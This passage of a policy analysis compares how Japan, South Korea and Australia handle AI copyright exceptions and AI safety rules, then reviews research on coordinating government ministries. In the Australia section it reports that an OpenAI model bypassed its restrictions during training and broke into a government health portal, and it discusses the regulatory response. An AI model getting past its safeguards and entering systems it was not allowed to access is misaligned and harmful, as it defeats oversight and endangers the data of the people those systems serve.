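In May 2025 Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act, the country's first general law on AI. The Act imposes no fines, but companies are expected to cooperate with government policy, and the government can examine cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and issue guidance. The Act created an AI Strategic Headquarters, which the prime minister chairs and which includes every minister. The headquarters started work in September 2025 and drafted a national plan that the cabinet adopted that December. The Act did not change Article 30-4, so the headquarters inherited a copyright rule that was already seven years old.

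On 30 September 2025 OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator, and users soon made clips with recognisable anime characters. Minoru Kiuchi, then the minister for intellectual property strategy, asked OpenAI not to infringe copyright. In late October CODA, a trade body that fights piracy of Japanese content abroad, demanded that OpenAI stop training on its members' works without permission. CODA argued that Japanese law generally requires prior permission and that offering an opt-out afterwards does not remove liability.

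CODA's argument is stronger about the videos than about the training. Article 30-4 allows copying for analysis but not showing an audience someone else's character. If OpenAI copied the works in the United States, Japanese law may not apply to the training. The dispute therefore isn't evidence that the 2018 rule failed. But the rule covers only training, so disputes over outputs, where creators can most easily see harm, have to be settled separately. The government responded with a request to one company and did not propose narrowing the exception.

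### South Korea: two official answers in 18 days

South Korea's Copyright Act has contained a fair use clause since December 2011. It allows uses that do not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm the author's legitimate interests. Courts apply the clause case by case, and the law firm Shin & Kim (2026) notes that it lacked clear criteria.

On 27 November 2025 South Korea's culture ministry said that a text and data mining exception was unlikely and that it would adapt the existing system on the basis of fair use, according to MLex's *South Korea unlikely to adopt TDM exemption for AI developers, ministry says* (2025). On 15 December the National AI Strategy Committee, which the president chairs, published a draft action plan that asked the same ministry to prepare a revision of the Copyright Act by the second quarter of 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's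 *Gov't committee faces backlash after 'use first, settle later' AI data training*. In Task 32 of the draft, the committee called for explicit exceptions for collecting and analysing data available on the web. It also argued that the ministry's planned guidance on fair use would not remove enough legal uncertainty.

The committee's concern about guidance was reasonable. A developer that trains on billions of documents cannot ask a court about each one, and it could lose a lawsuit years after it has spent the money. But an exception would have moved the risk to creators, who would have had to discover the copying and then ask for payment.

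On 13 January 2026, sixteen groups of creators and copyright holders, including the Korea Music Copyright Association, demanded that the committee withdraw Task 32 (Lee, in *Cultural content groups demand withdrawal of AI action plan*). In a joint statement, they called the plan "an attempt to fundamentally undermine copyright as a private property right". They also feared losing control over their works (Park, 2026, in *South Korean creator, copyright groups oppose ‘use first, pay later’ stance*).

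The committee partly retreated two days after the demand, telling the associations that "use first, compensate later" would not apply to works with clear owners and established markets, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Industry and Copyright Holders at Odds*. Under the final plan, the committee's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), released in February, the government will support trade in licences where a market for them exists. Otherwise, it will help owners refuse AI training, and developers may copy first and pay later only if the owner has not marked a refusal.

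Much depends on who decides whether a market exists. There is clearly a market for a film catalogue that a studio already licenses, but probably not for an old blog post, where the developer may not find anyone to pay. The condition also gives rights holders a reason to build licensing schemes quickly, since each new scheme removes more works from the exception.

### The outcome by December 2026

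On 26 February 2026 the culture ministry and the Korea Copyright Commission published the fair use guide that the committee had called insufficient. The guide treats commercial uses that replace the market for the original as clear infringement. It deems news summaries that absorb whole articles illegal and treats data analysis as exempt (Asia Business Daily's *AI News-Summary Services That Swallow Entire Articles Deemed 'Illegal'*). Lee reports that the science and culture ministries presented the guide together, and the committee joined them in promising to pursue further reforms. Developers thus had a single guide from ministries that might have issued rival ones, though it was the culture ministry's own.

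While the exception was still under discussion, opposition to it spread abroad. In May, 19 groups, including the Directors Guild of Korea and the Motion Picture Association, sent the committee and a member of parliament a letter titled *Text and Data Mining (TDM) exception for copyrighted works* (2026). They cited Britain's decision two months earlier to drop its preferred opt-out and Australia's refusal of an exception. They also argued that a growing licensing market made an exception unnecessary, that a broad one would probably breach international copyright treaties, and that no country had shown a direct link between weaker copyright and successful AI.

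The last claim is hard to refute, since Japan has had its exception for years and the leading models still come from the United States and China. But copyright may still matter to a smaller developer that lacks the lawyers to negotiate licences. The claim about licensing is weaker for individuals than for studios. Steven Tepp, a former lawyer at the US Copyright Office, told a forum in Seoul in November that large publishers already have contracts with AI companies, while individual writers, photographers and composers struggle to get paid.

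The committee's deadline passed with no exception in force. The National Assembly's February amendment to the Copyright Act dealt with illegal copies online (Digital Policy Alert's *Partial Amendment to Copyright Act (Act No. 21336)*). In November the culture ministry was still studying changes to the law, and developers still had to check each work's owner and terms separately, according to 이 (2026), *저작권 등록 때 AI 활용 밝히도록…정부, 제도 개선 추진*.

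To make that checking easier, the ministry aims to have a platform by the end of 2026 that lists who owns a work, on what terms they license it and whether they accept AI training, starting with text and music. It has also drafted two standard contracts, one for licensing works for AI training and one for transferring the copyright. It held a public hearing on them on 26 November and intends to issue them by the end of the year (이 (2026), in *AI 학습용 저작물 이용 기준 마련…문체부, 표준계약서 공청회 개최*). Such tools could serve both sides, since many creators are open to using AI. Park (2026), in *KOMCA seeks rules for AI music*, reports a survey in which more than 73 per cent of music creators had used it or intended to.

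On Nilsson, Griggs and Visbeck's scale, South Korean copyright law probably scores −1 or −2 against the aim of training models at home. It adds cost and legal risk, but South Korean companies have kept building their own models. Like Britain, South Korea has one rule for everyone and has given up neither copyright protection nor domestic AI training, but developers cannot yet rely on the rule staying the same. Japan's rule has been more stable, with its copyright exception surviving the arrival of generative AI, a new AI law and the dispute over anime.

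### Who is responsible under South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, makes the science ministry responsible for the national AI plan and for most rules on AI, including those for "high-impact" systems in fields such as health care. Where another law has a special provision, that provision applies instead. The privacy commission therefore keeps its powers under data protection law, and the culture ministry keeps its authority over copyright. The science minister is also a deputy prime minister, but he cannot use the AI Basic Act to authorise copying that the Copyright Act forbids.

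The action plan contains 326 recommendations with deadlines, 121 of them for the science ministry. The culture ministry is not among the ten bodies that the plan lists as having the most recommendations, and its influence over training data came from a single statute.

The plan also proposes a standing council to prevent ministries' separate AI bills from clashing with existing laws or regulating companies twice. Members and ministers introduced 477 bills that mention AI between May 2024 and October 2026, compared with 170 in the whole of the previous four-year parliament. On 6 November the committee adopted a common framework under which ministries should amend the AI Basic Act or another existing law before proposing a new one, and the committee will monitor whether they do (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). This might prevent duplicate rules, but the framework does not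 specify whose aim prevails when two existing laws conflict, as they do over training data.

Meanwhile the government has opened up data that it controls, which avoids the argument with creators. An October amendment to the AI Basic Act requires state-funded projects to share their training data through a public site, AI Hub (이 (2026), in *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화*).

The Act does not apply to AI used only for defence or national security, and the November framework prioritises a separate law for that field. The action plan already calls for the armed forces to adopt AI much faster than they buy ordinary weapons, which can take more than ten years. Unless parliament passes the separate law soon, the defence ministry will expand its use of AI without being bound by the country's main AI law. The science ministry would have to ask for a safety test of a military system because it could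 not require one under the Act.

### Timing or structure?

Timing may help explain the difference between the two countries. Japan passed its exception before creators saw a reason to organise, and South Korea proposed one after they had. Scharpf and Mohr's point about vetoes suggests why this would have a lasting effect, since vetoes now protect the exception in Japan and the need for permission in South Korea.

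The other explanation is who chairs the body that coordinates ministries. A committee under the head of government should find it easier to overrule a culture ministry. But South Korea had such a committee, which asked for a copyright exception and did not get one. Japan's AI headquarters was created seven years after the country's rule passed, so it cannot explain the rule. However, a similar headquarters for intellectual property, also under the prime minister, had existed since 2003 and had called for more flexible exceptions.

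| | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal for a broad exception | Before generative AI | After ChatGPT |
| Organised opposition at the time | Little | Sixteen groups within a month |
| Coordinating body at the time | Headquarters of all ministers, under the prime minister | Committee of ministers and outside experts, under the president |
| Existing law | No general fair use | Fair use clause since 2011 |
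| Result | Broad exception with limits | No exception so far |

The chair's rank is about the same in both countries, so rank alone cannot explain the result. Nearly everything else differs. Japan's ministers sat on the body whose policy they had to carry out, while the South Korean committee issued recommendations to a ministry that had just declared the opposite view. The fair use clause also gave South Korea's culture ministry a plausible reason to say that no new exception was needed, a reason Japan's ministry did not have. With only two countries to compare and several differences that all point the same way, any or all of them could have produced the outcome. The effect of timing cannot be tested either, since Japan's proposal came in 2018 and South Korea's in 2026.

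South Korea's action plan asked for easier use of both personal data and copyrighted works. In July 2026 the government announced a privacy reform that would let developers train on original personal data where this is unavoidable and they take safeguards (이 (2026), in *정부, AI 시대 개인정보 보호·활용 체계 전면 개편…'AI 학습 특례' 도입*). The committee and the year were the same for both requests, but the privacy exception moved forward and the copyright one did not. Musicians have an association that can object within a month, while the people whose records would train a model mostly do not. This gives some support to the part of the timing explanation about organised interests, though the privacy authority may have been more willing than the culture ministry.

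Other countries fit the timing explanation fairly well. The European Union passed its exception with an opt-out in 2019 and Singapore passed a broad one in 2021, both before ChatGPT, while Britain and Australia backed away afterwards. But acting early does not guarantee a broad rule, since Britain's 2014 exception was narrow. The later cases are also not independent, because the groups that wrote to the South Korean committee in May used Britain and Australia as arguments, so each refusal made the next one more likely. The best test of the timing explanation would be a government that passes a broad exception now, despite opposition from organised creators and with the support of a strong coordinating body.

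## Australia: mandatory safety rules, productivity policy and copyright

The groups lobbying South Korea's committee cited Australia because it refused a copyright exception for AI training in 2025, which kept creators' existing legal protection in place. Australia also shelved its plan for mandatory AI safety rules that year. The plan had lost the minister behind it, and economic advisers thought existing law could achieve most of its aims. In November 2026, after an OpenAI model had broken into a government health portal, the prime minister announced a different set of mandatory rules.

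### The guardrails of 2024

In September 2024 the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which coordinated AI policy, proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings. After consulting the public, it had concluded that existing regulation was "not fit for purpose" for AI's distinct risks and that voluntary principles were no longer enough (*Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, 2024).

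The guardrails would have required companies that build AI systems and organisations that use them to manage risks, check the quality and legality of their data, test systems before release, monitor them afterwards and keep records for inspection. Both would also have had to let a human intervene, tell people when AI helped to make a decision about them, offer a way to challenge the decision, and certify that they complied.

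Under the mandatory rules, if hiring counted as high-risk, the developer of software that sifts job applications would have had to test whether it marked down older applicants, and an employer using it would have had to tell applicants. Discrimination law applies to the employer anyway, but an applicant who doesn't know that software rejected her has little reason to complain.

The proposal also treated general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, as high-risk regardless of how they were used. Their developers would have had to test them for dangerous capabilities.

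The department left open whether Parliament would write the guardrails into existing laws one at a time, pass a framework law that amended those laws together, or pass a single AI Act. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, which regulates privacy, broadly supported the guardrails. Its *DISR proposals paper for introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* favoured the framework law because a new AI regulator might duplicate the work of existing regulators.

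In the Australian Government's *The Albanese Government acts to make AI safer* (2024), Ed Husic, then the industry minister, argued that the rules would help adoption because more people would use AI if they trusted it. The economic agencies assumed that the rules would hinder adoption.

### The economic agencies' case

In December 2024 the treasurer, Jim Chalmers, asked the Productivity Commission, an independent body that advises on economic reform, how to raise productivity. In its August 2025 interim report, the Commission called for a pause in all work on the guardrails, according to Allens' *Harnessing AI and data through a new regulatory blueprint* (2025). It published its final report, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), that December.

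The Commission argued that AI mostly makes old harms, such as fraud and discrimination, easier to commit or more common, and that laws against them already exist. It therefore said each agency should look for gaps in its own laws and fill them with rules that apply to any technology, using AI-specific rules only as a last resort. It accepted the guardrails as voluntary guidance, which it thought well suited to firms without formal risk procedures, but had three objections to making them compulsory.

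The Productivity Commission argued that the proposal ignored what existing or new technology-neutral laws could do. This seems overstated, because one of the three legal options was to put the guardrails into existing laws. The Commission had a stronger objection that every general-purpose model above an unspecified threshold would count as high-risk, which could have included common chatbots. It also complained that the guardrails regulated processes such as testing and record-keeping without directly preventing harm. That is true of most safety regulation, and the Commission accepted that cars must meet design rules before anyone can import them. A frontier model built in California and sold in Australia seems similar to an imported car.

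The Commission's evidence that rules would slow adoption was indirect. It estimated that AI could add about A$116 billion to the economy over a decade, but that figure does not measure what the guardrails would cost. It also cited studies of Europe's privacy law, including one that found that technology venture investment in Europe fell by 24 per cent relative to the United States after the law came in. That law covers almost every firm that handles personal data, so it is a poor guide to the effects of rules for high-risk uses. Businesses also told the Commission that uncertainty was making them hesitate. One of them, the accounting software company MYOB, wanted to know what had become of the guardrails, and the government could have answered that by either legislating them or clearly rejecting them.

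Much of the disagreement was about whether to review existing laws before introducing the guardrails. The Human Technology Institute, a research group, proposed doing both at the same time. The Policymaker's *Making AI safe, responsible and productive for Australia* also accepted that the reviews mattered but argued that delay could expose people to significant harm. The Commission replied that nobody could design the guardrails well without knowing where the gaps were. That is a good reason to do the reviews first, but the Commission called for them "urgently" without setting a date after which the government should act on the information it had. Without a deadline, the reviews can delay the guardrails indefinitely, even if nobody decides to abandon them.

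The Treasury, which oversees consumer law, did complete its review, finding in October 2025 that the law was basically fit to deal with AI (Fraser 2026, *Australia just outlined more ‘AI safety’ priorities*). According to the Productivity Commission, the review also found that the law's definition of "manufacturer" might need amending to clarify who is responsible along the AI supply chain. But consumer law protects people who buy things, so the Treasury's overall conclusion had little bearing on a model that harms someone who never bought it.

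### What the National AI Plan dropped

On 2 December 2025 the government published its National AI Plan, which relied on existing, largely technology-neutral laws. Johnson (2025) reported in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan* that the government had paused the guardrails and given business what it wanted. Eight days later the Productivity Commission welcomed the change.

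| | Dropped | Kept or added |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Ten mandatory guardrails | Voluntary guidance, condensed to six practices |
| Advice | A planned expert body, scrapped in February 2026 after 15 months and A$200,000 of preparation | AI Safety Institute |
| Legal basis | A possible new AI law | Existing laws and reviews of their gaps |

The government had announced the institute a week before the plan, as a technical and coordination hub that would create no new binding obligations (Bird & Bird's *Australian Government to establish AI Safety Institute*). It received A$29.9 million over four years, about A$7.5 million a year, which Fraser considers far too little for the work expected of it. It has nonetheless started testing frontier systems and completed a project on the risks of several AI agents interacting, according to the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*. But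 it could only advise, so developers could refuse its recommendations without breaking any rule.

The economic agencies had no power to block the guardrails. The industry department published both the proposal and the plan that replaced it. Fraser, a law researcher at Queensland University of Technology, dates the change to May 2025, when Tim Ayres succeeded Husic in a reshuffle, three months before the Commission's interim report. The Commission's advice probably mattered because it gave a new minister a respectable reason not to continue, and the plan's legal reasoning closely matches it. If Husic had stayed, he might have answered the Commission's objections in cabinet, but he might also have lost.

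The plan retained "keeping Australians safe" as one of its three aims but gave up the main instrument for achieving it. This made the government's documents more coherent, but only because the government had lowered its ambitions on safety.

### Copyright: the refusal that held

The Attorney-General's Department is responsible for copyright. Australian law requires AI developers to get permission before copying protected works for training, and the government confirmed in 2025 that it would not add a text and data mining exception (Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*). Scott Farquhar, chair of the Tech Council of Australia, had called the law a barrier even to Australian-born companies.

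This time the Productivity Commission did not push for deregulation. It proposed that the government watch for three years how licensing, creators' incomes and foreign court cases developed, and only then consider an independent review. Its reasoning depended on the kind of material:

- Anyone may already use works that are out of copyright or that carry an open licence.
- Developers can license books, music, films and news from publishers and studios, and have begun to do so.
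- Licensing the open web is close to impossible, because hundreds of millions of sites have owners whom nobody could negotiate with one by one.

Most training text for large language models comes from the open web, so copyright law largely keeps training out of Australia. But the Commission expected most of the economic benefit to come from using AI, and it noted that power prices and skilled labour also influence where companies train. A British estimate found that a commercial copyright exception would increase investment by only £0.8–1.8 billion. Even the Commission, whose job is to promote growth, therefore saw a weaker case for an exception than the technology industry suggested.

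In July 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, went further than ruling out the copyright exception. He said that no company should use Australian works without the artist's control, including control of the price, and that "anything less is theft" (Capital Brief's *Mandatory AI standards to hit parliament next year*). Ayres and Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, made a similar promise in a joint statement, the Australian Government's *AI in Australia's interests*. The statement gives no sign that either wanted a looser law. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) describes a continuing consultation on whether to strengthen creators' rights, with the exception still ruled out.

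The copyright question was still open in November, when The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) called the possible weakening of copyright law "a major point of contention". Albanese's promise also has limited practical effect, because Australian copyright law does not apply to training abroad, where most AI training happens.

### The Office of AI

Albanese created an Office of AI in his own department on 15 July 2026, the same month Britain set up its AI Taskforce. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI*, its job is to coordinate agencies to design and legislate an Australian AI standard and to "unlock AI training in Australia", with strong copyright protections. It works with the industry minister, the industry department and Charlton, and brings together ministers' separate work. Clayton Utz's *From Principles to Power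 Points* describes its purpose as replacing an issue-by-issue approach with one national framework.

Unlocking AI training while giving artists control is hard for general language models, for the reason the Commission gave about the open web. It is easier for a music generator trained on a licensed catalogue. The office has to find a rule that covers both, while its host department is also supporting reforms to reduce the regulatory burden on business. Whoever drafts the standard will therefore face the conflict between regulation and growth within a single department.

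At first the standard mainly covered data centres, which would have to underwrite their own new power supply and use water efficiently. A week later six ministers issued a joint list of AI safety priorities. The right-hand column below comes from Fraser, except the workplace entry, which comes from the ministers.

| Priority | Who leads | Earlier history |
|---|---|---|
| Digital duty of care, making companies address foreseeable harm | Communications minister | Promised in late 2024 |
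| Second round of privacy reform | Attorney-General | Promised consultation in 2024 |
| AI safety at work | Employment minister | One of five priorities of an existing forum |
| Consumer law on surveillance pricing and AI agents that shop for people | Assistant minister in the Treasury portfolio | Treasury had found the law basically fit in October 2025 |
| Rules for automated decisions by federal agencies | Attorney-General | Recommended in July 2023 by the inquiry into Robodebt, an unlawful automated welfare debt scheme |

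Fraser welcomed the renewed energy but argued that most of these were old, delayed policies under a new label. He found that nobody was clearly responsible for coordinating them, and he could not tell whether the Office of AI would be involved or what powers it would have. The list supports him on coordination, since it names a minister for each item but none for the whole.

### The rules of November 2026

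In June 2026 an OpenAI model bypassed its restrictions during training and broke into an Australian health statistics portal. OpenAI told the government only in September, by writing to a general inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times. The government commissioned a review and accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November. The same day it announced duties for frontier developers, which Telecompaper's *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting* describes as part of the planned AI standards law.

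| | Guardrails proposed in 2024 | Duties announced in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers and users of high-risk AI, and general-purpose developers | Frontier AI companies operating in Australia |
| Testing | By the organisation, with certification | Independent evaluation |
| Security | Cyber protection as part of data governance | Controls throughout development and deployment |
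| Incidents | No separate duty among the ten | Rapid notification to the government |
| People affected by AI decisions | Notice and a way to challenge | None among the announced duties |
| Enforcement | Undecided | New regulator with significant penalties |

Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that the review recommended criminal penalties for the worst breaches. The new regulator is to work with the AI Safety Institute, which would give the institute's technical findings some legal force. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* says that ministers also want the cyber security agencies to work more closely together.

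### Does the economic agencies' case survive?

The claim that existing law is enough has not held up for frontier models. The government now wants specific rules on processes such as testing and reporting for general-purpose AI, a category whose inclusion the Commission had criticised. The review that found the gap in existing law came after the break-in, though the Commission could reply that the government is following its method by filling a gap that a review found. The gap also lay between agencies, since neither the medicines regulator nor the Treasury had reason to ask whether a foreign developer must report what its model does during training.

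However, the incident does not show that dropping the guardrails was a mistake. A law proposed in late 2024 might not have been in force by June 2026, and the duty to test a system before putting it on the market might not have applied to a prototype being trained abroad. The reporting duty would have helped most, but it was not one of the ten guardrails.

For ordinary businesses, the Commission's view has largely prevailed. Hospitals and shops that use AI have no new general duty, and an applicant rejected by software still depends on discrimination law and whatever comes of the July priorities. Nobody has measured whether the lack of a new duty has made firms adopt AI faster. In early 2025, when the guardrails were still officially under consideration, 82 per cent of firms with 200 to 500 employees had adopted AI, against 33 per cent of those with fewer than five. Both groups faced the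 same proposal, so it cannot explain most of the gap, although compliance would probably have cost small firms proportionally more.

The Commission was right that uncertainty is expensive, and the government has since added to it. In 26 months it proposed mandatory rules, set them aside and announced different ones. The latest are due to go to parliament in early 2027 in a bill that also covers power, water and copyright. Combining these issues gives the Office of AI a reason to settle them together, but it also means that a dispute over one could delay the others. In Britain, a fight over copyright delayed a data bill that was mostly about other things, and a similar fight in Canberra could hold up the duty to report a break-in.

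## What has reduced conflicts between ministries in other policy fields

Environment ministries had this problem decades before technology ministries did. They set goals for clean air or lower emissions, while the transport, energy and farming ministries made most of the decisions that determined whether those goals were met. Governments have tried shared strategies, legal duties with an independent monitor, ministry mergers, and small units that work for the head of government. The research on these remedies is uneven, and much of it relies on interviews, but it fairly consistently suggests that a ministry is more likely to respect a shared goal if it faces some consequence for ignoring it.

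### Strategies and committees

Environmental policy integration means bringing environmental aims into the policies of other ministries. The European Union has required it by treaty since 1997, which is stronger legal backing than most AI strategies have. Jordan and Lenschow (2010), in *Policy paper environmental policy integration*, reviewed the research and found wide political commitment but deep disagreement about how to apply the principle. They found few practices that one country could easily copy from another, and very little knowledge of what happened when governments applied it.

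Runhaar, Wilk and colleagues, in *Policy Integration*, reviewed 97 cases, mostly European, of efforts to build environmental aims into other policies. They drew the cases from 70 empirical papers found through a journal database. Of these cases, 94 had produced some policy output, such as an environmental objective in an energy plan. In 38 of the 94, the output did not achieve even coordination, meaning avoiding contradictions between policies or compensating for the resulting damage. Another 34 achieved coordination, 12 gave environmental aims equal weight, and one gave them priority. Only 21 cases reported concrete measures or effects, although in 31 others the original researchers had apparently not looked for any.

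They also compared the tools that governments had used. The percentages below come from their counts.

| Tool | Cases with a policy output | At least coordination | Concrete outcomes reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedures such as monitoring, reporting and impact assessments | 24 | 63% | 42% |
| Voluntary schemes | 14 | 57% | 36% |
| Organisational structures and resources | 47 | 64% | 30% |
| Economic incentives | 25 | 48% | 24% |
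| Information and guidance | 47 | 51% | 23% |
| Constitutional and legal provisions | 46 | 50% | 17% |
| Top-down regulation | 64 | 50% | 16% |

Procedures did well, although governments seldom used them. Runhaar and colleagues warn that most cases combined several tools, so nobody can credit a result to any one of them. Governments that monitor their policies also have more outcomes to report, which may explain the last column. Still, it makes sense that procedures would help. An official who has to write an impact assessment must put the expected harm on paper, where opponents can quote it later. This is a small deterrent, but it applies to every decision.

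A general commitment requires much less. One paper in the review describes how businesses applying for regional development money could often define their own green credentials by ticking a box on the form.

The Sustainable Development Goals, which the United Nations adopted in 2015, are the largest trial of a shared strategy without penalties. A minister who disregarded a goal risked little more than embarrassment at a UN forum. The more than 3,000 studies of the goals published between 2016 and April 2021 mostly found changes in language. About 176 countries presented voluntary reviews of their progress, but there is little evidence that governments reallocated much money. They tended to carry out the goals that fit their existing policies. Paraguay adopted its 2030 development plan a year before the goals and never merged the two.

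Some governments gave responsibility for the goals to one or two ministries, and others gave it to the head of state or government. The research does not show that either arrangement worked better, so it does not support the view that moving a policy to the centre of government is enough to make other ministries follow it.

### Legal duties with an independent monitor

Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 makes climate goals harder to ignore. It set a target for 2050, initially an 80 per cent cut in emissions from 1990 levels. It also requires "carbon budgets", legal limits on the whole economy's emissions in each five-year period, set 12 years in advance. The Climate Change Committee, an independent body of experts, recommends each budget and reports to Parliament every year on progress. The government must respond to these reports and publish plans for meeting the budgets, and anyone who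 thinks it has broken the law can try to take it to court.

*10 years of the UK Climate Change Act* (Fankhauser, Averchenkova and Finnegan, 2018) draws on interviews with 33 civil servants, politicians, industry representatives and policy experts. The clearest conflict between ministries it describes dates from 2011, when the Treasury led opposition across government to the fourth carbon budget. Supporters of the budget recommended by the Committee on Climate Change won. The law helped them because it required the government to adopt some budget, so the Treasury could not win by leaving the matter undecided, as a ministry can under negative coordination. The committee's recommendation was also public, so ministers would have had to defend choosing a weaker budget. A former civil servant said that officials could answer a reluctant new minister by pointing out that the targets were the law.

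The Act's effect on emissions is harder to establish. Emissions fell by 41 per cent between 1990 and 2016 while the economy grew by more than 65 per cent, but the fall began well before the Act, and the switch from coal to gas, the decline of heavy industry and the financial crisis all contributed. Interviewees gave the Act most credit for changes in electricity, where the low-carbon share rose from 20 per cent in 2008 to 45 per cent in 2016, though EU renewable energy law also encouraged this. They may also overrate the Act because they work on climate policy. *The impact of strategic climate legislation* (Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan, 2021) reports that most interviewees thought the Act had improved how government makes climate policy, but that they disagreed about whether it prevented backsliding.

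The Act changed some departments more than others. Two interviewees thought it had hardly influenced thinking in the housing ministry. In 2015 the government abandoned its aim of making new homes zero-carbon. Rutter, in *The Treasury’s interim review is a major step*, holds the chancellor responsible for that decision.

The design of the Act may partly explain this. It makes the government as a whole legally responsible for missing the target, with very few consequences for the ministry that caused the miss. The carbon budget covers the whole economy, and no department has its own share, so if the housing ministry allows homes that emit more, some other sector has to cut further. By contrast, each department's senior official answers for that department's spending. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a witness told MPs that this had sometimes pushed departments working on joint programmes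 back into their silos.

Germany's climate law, as it stood in early 2024, made each federal ministry responsible for its own sector's yearly emissions and required any ministry whose sector went over the limit to present an immediate programme of cuts. *Impacts of climate framework laws* (Averchenkova, Higham and colleagues, 2024) examines the German, Irish and New Zealand laws through 73 interviews. Interviewees in Germany said the sector limits had made it clearer who was falling behind but had not made ministries work together. The Climate Cabinet, a committee of ministers, helped to prepare the law in 2019 and then stopped meeting, and the law did not require it to continue. Politicians were already debating whether to amend the sector limits, which is perhaps to be expected, because a rule that singles out one ministry gives that ministry a reason to want the rule changed.

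Coordinating committees did better in Ireland and New Zealand, where the law required the government to produce a climate plan and the committees had to prepare it or see it carried out. The wording of the duties also mattered. Irish public bodies must make decisions "consistent with" the national climate plan, and interviewees linked this wording to greater accountability. New Zealand's law lets public bodies take the targets into account "if they think fit", and its courts have confirmed that officials need not consider the law's goals in every decision.

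Legal duties also brought in staff and money. An interviewee from Irish local government recalled that no local authority had anyone working on climate action before the law changed in 2021, and that all of them then created posts. A New Zealand interviewee explained that department heads with limited budgets first ask what the law requires. But a determined government can reverse these gains. By early 2024, New Zealand's new government had reportedly asked for staff cuts of 6.5 or 7.5 per cent.

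An independent monitor can report a failure but may have little power to correct it. Britain's Climate Change Committee warned for years that policies were falling short of the targets, but the gap remained. CETEx's *Getting back on track* compares carbon budgets with the government's ordinary budget process and proposes an annual event in Parliament to make the committee's findings harder to overlook. Dudley (2024) examined 700 of the committee's recommendations and notes that very little was known about their influence on policy.

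The British people interviewed in 2018 were mostly sure that Parliament would not repeal the Climate Change Act. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal it. The Act has lasted through several changes of government, as few coordination mechanisms have, but part of its strength came from a cross-party agreement that no longer holds.

### Merging ministries

Merging ministries puts both sides of a dispute under one minister, who can then choose between them. There are good estimates of what mergers cost, but hardly any of what they achieve.

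The Institute for Government's *Creating and dismantling government departments* puts the direct cost of a new British department at £15 million or more and the lost productivity at up to a further £34 million. Johnstone (2019), in *IfG reveals £15m cost of setting up new departments*, explains the productivity estimate. The researchers, Tim Durrant and Gemma Tetlow, assumed that a fifth of the staff lose a fifth of their output for ten months. That comes to

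0.2 × 0.2 × 10/12 ≈ 3.3 per cent

of a year's staff costs, or £34 million for the business and energy department that Theresa May created in 2016. They call the assumption conservative, but it is a judgement and not a measurement.

Aligning pay can make merging ministries expensive. Tony Blair's government spent about £173 million creating the Department for Work and Pensions in 2001, including £140 million to bring two sets of salaries into line. The merger that produced the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office cost at least £24.7 million, and turnover in one senior grade nearly doubled, according to Civil Service World's *What does a century of MoG changes tell us about Burnham’s approach*.

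Staff surveys offer one of the few comparisons with departments that did not merge. According to the Institute for Government, engagement scores in May's business and energy department fell below those of the two departments it replaced, in a year when the civil service average rose. The scores measure morale, not whether energy and business policy became more consistent.

The best case for merging ministries is the Department for Work and Pensions, which combined benefit payments with help in finding work. Before the merger, a committee of the Treasury and the departments concerned compared the options and ran local trials. Johnstone reports the researchers' verdict that the change has stood the test of time. The two services had many of the same users, which probably made their aims easier to reconcile than those of, for example, a copyright office and an AI ministry.

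Other mergers replaced one conflict between ministries with another. Gordon Brown put universities under the business department in 2009 to support innovation, and Theresa May returned them to the education department in 2016 to reconnect them with schools. Each move strengthened one of these links and weakened the other. The Department of Energy and Climate Change combined energy policy and emission cuts, but Fankhauser and colleagues note that it also separated emission cuts from preparation for a warmer climate.

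A merger can also make the weaker aim easier to ignore. Two ministers who disagree can take their dispute to the cabinet, but inside a single department the officials who lose have no minister of their own to speak for them. When Theresa May merged the climate department into the business department, some people feared that climate would become a lower priority for this reason. Durrant and Tetlow suggest trying joint ministers or joint offices before merging departments.

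### Units under the head of government

Tony Blair set up the Prime Minister's Delivery Unit in 2001, under Michael Barber, to see that departments carried out his main promises. Delivery units are small teams that collect data on a few priorities and report directly to the head of government. Ministers with poor figures therefore have to explain them to the person who can end their careers, which puts more pressure on them personally than any strategy does.

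Before-and-after comparisons look impressive. In England, the number of patients who had waited a year or more for an operation fell from over 40,000 in 2001 to under 10,000 in 2003, according to the Centre for Public Impact. In Punjab, Pakistan, where the chief minister ran a similar unit, primary school enrolment rose from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent after 2011, and attendance by vaccinators rose from 22 to over 90 per cent. The Punjab figures come from the Institute for Government (2016), which reported them with an event where the speakers were the chief minister and Barber, an adviser in Punjab.

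Neither comparison includes a similar place without a unit. British governments were also spending much more on health in those years, which would have shortened waiting lists anyway. Governments choose their targets and tend to publicise the ones they meet.

The broader evidence on delivery units is more mixed. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Do Delivery Units Deliver?* (2018) examines units in 14 Latin American and Caribbean governments and concludes that they contributed to results under certain conditions, and that management improved most where institutions were weak. The Education Commission's *The Role of Delivery Approaches in Education Systems Reform* (2023) counts 152 uses of the approach in 80 countries. But the Institute for Government's *Many 'delivery units' fail to live up to expectations* (2017) found that governments were closing many units almost as quickly as they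 created them. A unit's authority comes from one person, and ministers no longer face consequences for ignoring the unit once that person loses interest or leaves office.

These units also had a simpler task than settling conflicts between ministries. The health ministry is mainly responsible for hospital waiting times, and no other ministry has a conflicting goal. A unit can tell a prime minister that another ministry is delaying progress on a target, but the prime minister still has to decide which ministry should give way.

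### How far this applies to AI
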